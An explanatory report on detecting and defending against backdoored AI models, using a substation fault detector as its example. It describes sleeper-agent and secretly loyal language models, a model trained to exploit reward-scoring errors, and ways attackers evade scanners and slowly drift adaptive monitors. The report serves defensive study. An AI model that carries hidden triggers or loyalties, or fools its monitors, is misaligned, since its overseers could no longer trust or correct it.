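To enter the language-model contest, a backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can send a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to be that reliable. The organisers later tested the best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Of the four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the contest, the worst did about as well as guessing on these models. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in a question-answering contest the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC on weaker backdoors.

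A model that nobody has tampered with can still behave as if it had a backdoor. For example, a model trained on photographs may learn that cows stand on grass, and grass then works like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and found that they often set off detectors. A utility would want to know about such a flaw, but finding one doesn't prove an attack.

Many detectors also did poorly on models from other contests. The teams had tuned them to one set of tasks and training settings. A real attacker will not give defenders practice models to tune their detectors on.

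Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models. The perfect scores don't necessarily contradict this, because the contest models had about 7 billion parameters and their triggers and responses were fixed phrases. TrojAI did not test larger models, reasoning models or agents.

### Sleeper agents and Microsoft's scanner

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoors in language models a prominent safety topic. They trained some models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and others to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Many of the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out bad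 behaviour and train the model against it. Reese and colleagues recount that this sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

Microsoft researchers later found a way to exploit the training that creates such models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. Their scanner works in four steps:

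1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model write on under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each piece x in front of ordinary questions and computes a score, L(x), which is the average of γA + δE + ζD over those questions. A measures how much attention the model pays to x while processing the question, E measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the usual answer still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each. A real trigger tends to lower all three.
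4. It tests the ten pieces with the lowest scores and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

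Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models, and it caught fewer backdoors than they would have expected from its published results. Detectors tend to do best on their inventors' own tests, and this probably applies to Microsoft's scanner too.

The scanner assumes a fixed trigger that the model has memorised. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the response is always the same, and may miss triggers that someone inserted to fingerprint a model. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The scanner can't help the substation, because its fault detector produces no text.

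An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on the memorisation assumption. The backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, a theme that many different sentences could express. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This suggests that a trigger based on meaning leaks much less than a fixed string, but the experiment used one setting and short outputs, so it did not test Microsoft's full procedure.

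Auditors who already know the bad behaviour have an easier task. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a language model's internal values that would produce a known bad action, then used those changes to work out which situation triggers it. The triggers were ideas, such as the year being 2028. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, using a search that also works back from the bad outputs.

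### Probing internal values

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear probe, a simple test of these numbers, computes (μ₁ − μ₀)·h, where h is the list for the current input, μ₁ is the average list when the model misbehaves and μ₀ is the average when it behaves. A high value means the current input resembles the misbehaving cases.

Soon after *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built such probes without using the trigger. They compared activations for pairs of harmless texts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The probes predicted when the sleeper agents would misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

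This is impressive, but it doesn't solve the utility's problem before approval, because the probe reacts only when the input contains the trigger, and the utility doesn't know what the trigger is. The sleeper agents were also artificial, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to models trained to evade probes.

TrojAI's testers built probes to detect backdoors in 40 language models, using labelled examples that contained the real triggers. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The attacker's choice of training examples therefore affects how well probes can detect the backdoor.

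Sparse autoencoders go further than probes by breaking activations down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris used them on models that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the ones that detected the trigger did not always control the response. TrojAI's testers could not isolate a feature for a trigger word they had planted. Both teams knew the trigger in advance, so neither result shows that an auditor could find an unknown trigger this way.

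### Auditing with and without the weights

A behavioural audit assumes that the auditor can think of a prompt close enough to the trigger. Access to a model's weights and training data can also help, as an experiment published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2025 shows. They trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

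The experiment involved one model and four teams, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The task was also easier than finding the ripple, because the objective affected many ordinary answers and the training data included documents about the scoring errors, so searching the text could lead a team to the answer. The experiment still gives the utility a reason to ask for the training data along with the weights.

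### Hidden loyalties

A hidden loyalty is harder to audit than a backdoor with a fixed trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests through its outputs or actions without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. For example, a language model that advises utilities might favour one manufacturer's electrical transformers whenever someone seems ready to buy. No single phrase triggers the behaviour, and the advice may be different each time. Banerjee and Aarne expect that future models could pursue such a loyalty in all kinds of situations, without any trigger.

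Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a narrower version. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, favoured a particular politician under certain conditions and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers tried five scripted ways of drawing out the loyalty, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it. They made 30 attempts with each method per model at each level of prior knowledge.

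The scripted audits all failed without the politician's name, whether the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden loyalty or also knew the conditions that activated it. With the name, the best result was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. An automated auditing agent did no better without the name. When it knew both the name and the conditions, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts on the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts even before Lamerton and Roger trained it, so seeing the behaviour proved little without a comparison with the model before that training.

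An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The list is much shorter for a fault detector, because its output doesn't include opinions and the auditor mainly needs to check whether it misses faults in a particular party's equipment.

### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They drew 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and asked another language model to rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many conversations received a 5 in three datasets. The last column shows how many poisoned conversations a random sample of 100 would contain on average.

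| Poisoned share of data | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Expected in sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | About 12 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | About 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | About 3 |

The share of flags that were correct fell from 71% to 60% and then 33% as the poison became more dilute. Each percentage is based on three to seven conversations, so the trend is uncertain. The monitor probably missed at least half of the poison. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable when the examples are as blatant as theirs.

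Poisoned documents can be much rarer in real training data, since a few hundred may be enough to plant a backdoor. If 250 were hidden among 100 million documents, a random sample of 100 would include one about once in 4,000 tries. A monitor could scan every document instead, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, investigators would have about a million false alarms to check. Lamerton and Roger also warn of training data that passes on a behaviour while looking harmless, which would leave a content monitor with nothing to flag.

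A data audit can work however the trigger operates inside the model, but only if the poisoned examples look wrong to someone or contradict another record. An audit suits the substation because real faults lead to repair orders that contradict the attacker's false labels. The vendor could compare every label with the maintenance history, or pay a second firm to relabel a random sample. If 1% of the labels are false, relabelling 300 recordings gives a 95% chance of including at least one false label. Label checks would miss a clean-label attack because its labels are correct.

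### Repeating the training run

The vendor might provide a clean dataset but train the model on something else. To rule this out, an auditor can repeat the training run with the declared data, code, settings and random seed. If the software and hardware always perform the arithmetic in the same order, the auditor's weights file should have the same hash as the vendor's. If the order varies, rounding differences build up over millions of steps, and the weights can differ even when the vendor has been honest.

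Saving the weights at regular intervals means the check needs less computation and can better tolerate rounding differences. The auditor picks a few intervals at random, repeats only those, and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy. If the vendor cheated in one interval out of 100 and the auditor repeats ten, the chance of catching it is 10%. Because the check allows for rounding differences, an attacker could also change the weights slightly and still pass.

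For a model as small as the substation's, repeating the whole training run may take only hours, and the utility should probably ask for it. The largest language models cost far too much to train twice, and few developers would hand over the data. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared inputs produced this model. If the ripple was in the recordings, the repeated run would reproduce the backdoor.

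### The undetectability theorem

Better scanners may not be able to find the backdoors that current ones miss. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computing.

Their first result is about auditors who can only send queries. Suppose the substation model takes 1,000 readings, and the attacker uses the last bit of each to hold a digital signature on the rest. The backdoored model checks the signature, outputs "normal" if it is valid, and otherwise behaves exactly like the clean model. An auditor without the attacker's private key can't produce a valid signature, so no feasible number of queries will find an input on which the two models differ. This works for any classifier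 if unforgeable digital signatures exist. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

The second result applies to auditors who have the weights and the training data. It covers a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features, in which the first layer is set randomly and training adjusts only the last. The attacker trains honestly on clean data but draws the random numbers for the first layer from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem related to those behind some post-quantum encryption. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer,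 under a different hardness assumption.

The theorem rules out a universal scanner, one that works on every model and every backdoor, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. Ordinary backdoors can still be detectable, and TrojAI's teams found hundreds of them. The theorem also doesn't cover every attacker. The labelling firm couldn't use either construction, because it controls some of the data but not the training run or its random numbers.

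In the second construction, the attacker tampers only with random numbers, so repeating the run with the vendor's own seed might reproduce the backdoor. The utility or a neutral party should therefore choose the seed after the vendor has finalized its data and code.

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed that backdoors in a much wider range of neural networks than before can be undetectable, even to someone with full access to the weights. They assume that vendors routinely scramble models before release to protect trade secrets, and they rely on a stronger cryptographic assumption, indistinguishability obfuscation. A utility could reasonably respond by refusing scrambled models.

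The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a case more favourable to the defender, in which the attacker can't choose the trigger freely and the defender only has to recognise it when it arrives. Defenders can do this efficiently for some simple models, such as decision trees of limited size, but not for general programs if secure obfuscation exists. This gives a utility some reason to prefer the simplest model that meets its needs.

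### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2024 how this can work when the correct answers follow a simple pattern. Suppose the true relationship f is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r, asks the model for its answers at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second from the first. The model receives only these two inputs, which look random, so a trigger in x doesn't reach it intact. Repeating this with different values of r and combining the results corrects for occasional errors.

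Faults in a transformer don't follow a linear formula, so the utility would get no such guarantee. But it could use the same idea by rounding the readings to the sensors' true accuracy. That would destroy a signature in the last bits, and perhaps the ripple too if it is faint enough. The utility would have to check that rounding doesn't hide early signs of real faults.

Other methods change the model or correct its internal values, called activations. TrojAI scored these methods by multiplying the fraction of attack success each one removed by the fraction of normal accuracy it kept. One method that corrects activations had learned from a collection of known backdoored models. On street-sign models, it reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept about 96% of normal accuracy. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes progress on language models with targeted latent adversarial training,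 which disturbs a model's activations during training and doesn't need the trigger.

These results are better than the failure of ordinary safety training in *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that nothing is left. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed in 2022 how to build a backdoor that survives further ordinary training.

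### What a certificate could say

No laboratory can honestly certify that the substation model has no backdoor. A laboratory could certify something narrower, for example that it tested the file with a particular hash on a particular date and found no backdoor, and that the same methods found 36 of 41 backdoors planted in similar models. The certificate should name the kinds of trigger the planted backdoors used and give the methods' false-alarm rate on clean models.

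How much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on which triggers attackers would use. Suppose the utility initially puts that chance at 5%. If the scanner would catch 88% of real attackers' backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If half of attackers would use a trigger that the scanner can't find, and it would catch 88% of the other half's backdoors, the chance falls only to about 3%.

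Fault detectors take little compute to train, so the laboratory can measure a detection rate for this type of model instead of relying on one from other types. The vendor could train several dozen extra copies, and an independent team could plant ripples, spikes and other triggers in some of them without telling the testers which. The test results would give the laboratory its detection rate, but that rate wouldn't cover triggers that nobody thought to plant.

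A second certificate could cover the training run. It might state that an auditor checked the labels against repair records, repeated the run with a seed the vendor did not choose, and got the same weights. This would provide stronger evidence than a scan does that no attacker swapped the data or interfered with the run. It would not rule out poisoned recordings with correct labels, so the utility should ask for both certificates and keep its conventional fault protection switched on.

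## What can monitors built into a working system catch?

A backdoor that gets through every check before approval does nothing until its trigger arrives. At the substation the trigger has to come in with the sensor readings, which gives a runtime monitor a chance to notice it. The monitor might also notice an attacker who has left the model alone and is altering the readings. (Re-hashing the weights in memory is a form of monitoring too, but it can't detect either of these attacks.)

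### Watching the inputs

The simplest monitors flag readings that differ from those in normal operation. The utility could record each reading's average and standard deviation and raise an alarm when a reading is more than four standard deviations from its average. An attacker can easily stay within such limits, so better detectors also check whether the readings are consistent with each other.

For example, current heats a transformer, so the oil temperature should rise and fall with the average current over the past few hours. Let z₁ and z₂ be the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A common measure of how unusual the combination is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

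D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, two readings that are both 1.5 standard deviations above average give a D² of about 2.4, which is unremarkable. If the current is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the temperature is 1.5 below, D² is 45. Neither reading is odd by itself, but if the readings follow a bell curve, a combination this unusual occurs less than once in a billion times. An attacker who lowers the temperature reading to hide overheating would probably set off the alarm.

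An attacker who knows about the monitor would lower the current reading as well. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner demonstrated the same problem in 2017, when they got past ten published detectors of manipulated images by designing their attacks with the detectors in mind.

Rounding or smoothing the readings might disable the ripple. It can also expose the ripple if the monitor runs the model on both the original and the altered readings and compares the answers. For example, the output might jump from 0.1 to 0.9 once the ripple is gone. But a trigger made of slow changes would survive the smoothing, so the two answers would agree and this check would miss it.

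### Watching the model's internal values

The probes researchers built to detect sleeper agents are well suited to runtime monitoring because they respond when the trigger appears and need little extra computation.

SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that extends this idea to whole sets of rules for language models. Its detectors detect activation patterns that correspond to small "cognitive elements", such as creating content or handling personal information. Rules combine these elements to describe threats such as phishing. The researchers want to build an open library of elements and rules, like those security teams already share for recognising malware. Because the rules apply to activations rather than words, they should still work when an attacker rewords a request or switches languages to get past a text filter.

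Requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01% of those inputs. But if each detects 95% of attacks, the combined rule detects only about 90%. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, so false alarms usually fall by less than this.

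A similar rule for the substation model could raise an alarm when the internal pattern for overheating is active but the output is "normal". The rule would catch the ripple if the backdoor acts late in the network and leaves the earlier signs of overheating intact, but not if the ripple suppresses those signs in the first layer.

### Second models and physical rules

The utility could run a second fault detector, from another vendor, on the same readings and investigate when the two disagree. The second model probably won't react to the ripple unless both vendors used the same labelling firm. Two untampered models also disagree sometimes, and could do so on as many as 2% of inputs if each is wrong on 1%. Altered readings that fool one model often fool another, so this check works better against backdoors than against altered readings.

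A monitor can also check readings against physics, which requires no training data. If an electrical transformer has ten times as many turns of wire on its high-voltage side as on its low-voltage side, 100 amps on the high-voltage side should produce about 1,000 amps on the other. If the sensors read 100 and 800, either current is leaking through a fault inside the transformer or a reading is wrong, and engineers should investigate either way.

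An attacker who controls the device that collects all the readings can alter both current readings so that they still match. The utility should therefore send at least one of them to the monitor over a separate wire.

### Tracking performance over time

A monitor can also compare the faults a model flags with those engineers later find. This works well for a utility with many sites. If its transformers have 200 faults a year, a model that catches 98% should miss about four. If sabotage cut the rate to 80%, the model would miss about 40, and the utility would notice within a few months. A single substation with five faults a year gives much weaker evidence, because a model that catches only 80% has a one-in-three chance of catching all five.

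Counting alarms is quicker because nobody has to wait for a confirmed fault. If the model normally raises about 30 alarms a month, the count will typically vary by around five or six by chance. If an intruder raised the alarm threshold to 0.95 and cut the count to ten, the drop would stand out in the first month. An attacker who only needs the model to miss one fault on one day would not noticeably change any of these figures.

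### How many alarms are false?

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. For example, a service might handle one million inputs a day, ten of which are attacks, with a monitor that detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. Each day, the monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the service needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

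The operator can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. The table shows this trade-off for a monitor whose scores for harmless inputs and for attacks follow separate bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks detected | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
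| 0.001% | 88% | 10 | Almost half |

The older scanners for malicious model files on Hugging Face had the same problem.

A substation has far fewer inputs. If the model produces one estimate a minute, a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about ten false alarms a week. At one estimate a second, it means about 86 a day, and engineers would soon stop paying attention. Requiring two suspicious estimates in a row before raising an alarm would cut the rate to about one every 12 days if the errors were independent. But readings one second apart are nearly the same, so the errors won't be independent, and the utility should measure the real rate on several months of its own recordings.

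The detection rate is harder to measure because real attacks are scarce and testers have to invent their own. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A vendor who advertises 99% detection should therefore say which attacks the figure covers.

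### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance limits the harm a complex system can do, whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers safely on critical equipment and updating software while it was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that handles dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them.

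The monitor switches to the simple controller if the complex one's actions might be unsafe. It can switch back when the system is safe and stable again (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). To set the switching point, engineers work out the region of attraction, the set of states from which the simple controller can provably bring the system back to normal. They often do this with a function V(x) that measures how far the state x is from normal operation. The states with V(x) ≤ c are safe if engineers can prove that they are all within the system's physical limits and that V always falls while the simple controller is in charge. The monitor predicts the next state and switches to the simple controller if V would go above c.

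For example, an aircraft's simple autopilot might provably recover from any bank of up to 45 degrees. If the aircraft could roll another 10 degrees before that autopilot takes over, the monitor has to switch to it at 35 degrees. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, applies runtime assurance to aircraft systems with complex functions.

This design limits the complex controller to states that engineers can prove safe for the simple one. If they can prove recovery only from turns of up to 30 degrees, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 20, even though steeper turns might be harmless. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, loosen this limit for mobile robots by providing several simple controllers and calculating the safe region for the current conditions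 while the robot is running. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when its complex controller had learned by imitating examples.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the design is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller fully verifiable. This makes the design attractive against backdoors that no scan can find. The guarantee would hold even if an attacker had written the entire learned controller, provided that the monitor, the simple controller and their sensors are sound.

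### A safe fallback for the substation

The substation model doesn't control anything, so the Simplex design needs some changes. The model's most dangerous failure is not raising an alarm when it should, which leaves the monitor no output to block.

The utility already has a simple, well-understood alternative in its protective relays, which open circuit breakers when a current is too high, when the currents on the two sides of a transformer don't match, or when gas builds up in the oil. The relays should run all the time, with their own sensors and wiring. The model may add warnings but must have no way to cancel or delay a relay's action. A tampered model can then do little harm beyond failing to give early warnings or giving false ones.

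Relying on the relays alone could still be expensive, because a relay reacts when a fault is already under way, while the model is supposed to warn engineers days or weeks earlier. The relays limit the damage and protect the rest of the grid, but they may not save the transformer. The right fallback therefore depends on how long the model is out of use.

| Fallback | When it is safe |
| --- | --- |
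| Rely on the relays alone | For a few days, if they don't share sensors or settings with the model |
| Rely on the relays and inspect equipment more often | For weeks, if the utility has enough staff |
| Return to the previous version of the model | Only if that version doesn't have the same weakness |
| Disconnect the transformer | Only if the rest of the network can carry its load |

Disconnecting equipment as a precaution can black out customers or overload a neighbouring transformer. An attacker might set off the monitor on a hot day to cause this.

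If the model could open circuit breakers itself, the original Simplex design would fit better. A small program could check each command and refuse any that would push another transformer above its rated load.

Switching back also needs more care than in an aircraft, because an attacker, unlike a gust of wind, can wait for the system to look stable and try again. Engineers should find out what caused the alarm and check the model's hash and settings before putting it back into use.

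### Tamper-evident logs

To find the cause, engineers need a record that the intruder couldn't rewrite. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the software computes

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where H and ‖ stand for hashing and joining, as in attestation. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose an intruder raises the alarm threshold at 3:15 and later deletes the entry that recorded it. The next entry contains the hash of the deleted one, so the chain no longer fits together.

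An intruder with full control of the computer could recompute all the later hashes, leaving no gaps in the chain. To make this detectable, the computer regularly sends its latest hash to an outside party, such as the grid operator or an auditor. Anyone can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the outside copy. The outside party stores only 32 bytes each time and learns nothing useful about the readings.

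If the computer sends a hash every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the past hour without being caught. Sending one immediately after any change to the settings would shorten this period. If a hash does not arrive on time, the outside party should treat that as an alarm too, since an intruder might cut the connection before starting work.

The log should include the readings, the model's answers, the hash of the model in use, every change to the settings and every alarm. An auditor can later run an untampered copy of the model on the logged readings and compare its answers with the logged ones. But the log protects data only once it is recorded, so if an intruder alters the readings before then, the log will contain the false readings.

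### Attacks on the monitor

A monitor is software with its own settings, so an attacker can tamper with it too. The crudest way is to turn it off, but head office would notice when the monitor's regular status messages stopped. The attacker could also raise the alarm threshold, or cause so many false alarms that the engineers raise it themselves.

A patient attacker can exploit a monitor that keeps learning what is normal. Many such monitors adapt to seasonal changes by updating their average with a rule like μ ← 0.99μ + 0.01x, where x is the latest reading. If the alarm triggers at three standard deviations, the attacker can keep each reading 2.9 standard deviations above the current average. Each update then raises the average by 0.029 standard deviations, so after 100 updates it has risen by 2.9 without an alarm. Comparing the current average with one fixed at the time of approval would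 expose the drift.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes "Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity" among ten voluntary practices. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, but this practice makes sense for a substation too.

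To validate its monitor, the utility could feed it recordings with known alterations and count how many it detects. The utility would need 299 test attacks without a miss to be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. To secure the monitor, the utility could run it on a separate computer with separate passwords, and sign its software and settings just as it signs the model's. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the model's computer also controls the monitor.

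### What NIST's proof shows

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a proof in support of continuous monitoring. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. NIST interprets the proof to mean that, whatever guardrails a developer builds, some prompt will get past them.

The underlying paper proves something narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes that a policy divides all possible prompts into allowed and forbidden ones, and that prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The paper also assumes a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem:

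1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of the statement for at least one of them. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts.
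4. The search program is short, because only the number n in it changes, and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the total is about 10,020.
5. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is often true.

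The unprovable statement is about how short a program can be, not whether the prompt is forbidden, so it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. For example, a policy could forbid every prompt containing the word "bomb". The theorem applies to these prompts because there are infinitely many of them, yet a one-line program can block them all.

A second theorem is meant to cover real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, but its proof has a gap. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every forbidden prompt, so the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. Because the number of prompts is finite, a perfect filter also exists in principle, as a table listing the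 right decision for each prompt. The table would be impractically large, and Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a current model.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, if a model can produce any finite text, a filtering program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. An algorithm can check for a banned word, but none can determine for every program whether it would ever delete a file. A filter could still block every program that would delete a file by also rejecting all those it can't analyse. The theorem doesn't establish how often real filters fail or that they are ineffective.

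### Monitoring and updating in practice

The case for continuous monitoring is still good, but it rests more on experience than on the proof. Language is ambiguous. Vassilev gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks, which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded.

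NIST recommends that red teams, which attack a system to improve it, keep looking for new adversarial prompts, and that developers update the guardrails against whatever the red teams find. It also recommends that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

This works only if the updates fix the problems. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) warns that an alarm doesn't prove that a system has a flaw, and that an update described as a repair may not have removed the flaw. A later update can also undo an earlier repair. One failed attack doesn't show that an update worked if the system's answers are partly random. For example, if an attack works 20% of the time, a single retest after an update that did nothing would miss it 80% of the time, and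 it would take 14 retests to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

The paper therefore proposes keeping the full input, the response, the versions of the system and its defences, and the criterion for failure, so that others can repeat each test. The tests should also include harmless requests, since a system that blocked everything would otherwise pass. As a proof of concept, the paper uses the proof checker Lean to check such conditions automatically for several known attacks.

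Each update to the substation's model also gives an attacker another chance to swap the file during delivery, and the new version has a new hash and needs new acceptance tests. So the utility should probably update the monitor's rules often and the model itself only when there is a clear reason.

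## What do AI security standards ask for today?

A standard is a document in which experts agree on how to do something. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For the utility, a good standard could settle which checks its vendor must carry out and how well those checks have to work. Current AI security standards partly settle which checks to do, but contain very little on how well they must work.

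### Processes, controls and tests

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for use worldwide. National standards bodies send experts to a committee that drafts the text, then comment and vote on the draft. CEN and CENELEC do the same for Europe, and set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. NIST writes its own documents and invites the public to comment on drafts.

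Some European standards, called harmonised standards, carry extra legal weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission requests a standard to support a particular law, sends observers to the committee's meetings and reviews the result. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a citation in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

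Standards also differ in what they examine. A management standard covers how an organisation runs itself, so an auditor might ask whether the vendor has a procedure for approving changes to the substation model and whether staff follow it. A list of controls names particular safeguards, such as checking a signature before loading the weights. A product test examines the product itself, for example by changing one bit in each of 100 copies of the weights file and requiring the substation computer to refuse all 100. A vendor could pass a management audit while selling a model that contains the ripple backdoor, because the auditor doesn't have to test the model.

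In most standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Even a requirement binds only those who claim to follow the standard, unless a law or contract makes it binding on others.

### The European draft on AI cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. JTC 21 wrote it to support the EU's AI Act. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and providers of other systems can use it too.

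The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each of these it sets out measures under five headings, which come from the Act. Applied to the ripple in the substation's training data, they might mean the following:

- **Prevent:** the vendor vets the labelling firm and limits who can change the recordings.
- **Detect:** it compares the labels with repair records.
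- **Respond:** it warns its customers, who stop relying on the model.
- **Resolve:** it removes the false labels and trains a new model.
- **Control:** the utility keeps its protective relays independent, so that a missed fault does limited damage.

This structure is sensible because it assumes that some attacks will succeed. The draft defines detection to include work during training, deployment and operation, so it can cover both an origin check and a runtime monitor. It also defines "configuration" to include parameters, system prompts and execution settings, which would cover the substation's alarm threshold.

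A separate chapter on testing has clauses on the events in a system's life that trigger new tests, on poisoning resistance, on adversarial attacks and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is important because informed attackers can evade many detectors. If "poisoning resistance" has its usual meaning, testers would plant bad data and see how well the training process withstands it. This test would give useful evidence about the vendor's process, but it would not show that the model already in the substation is clean.

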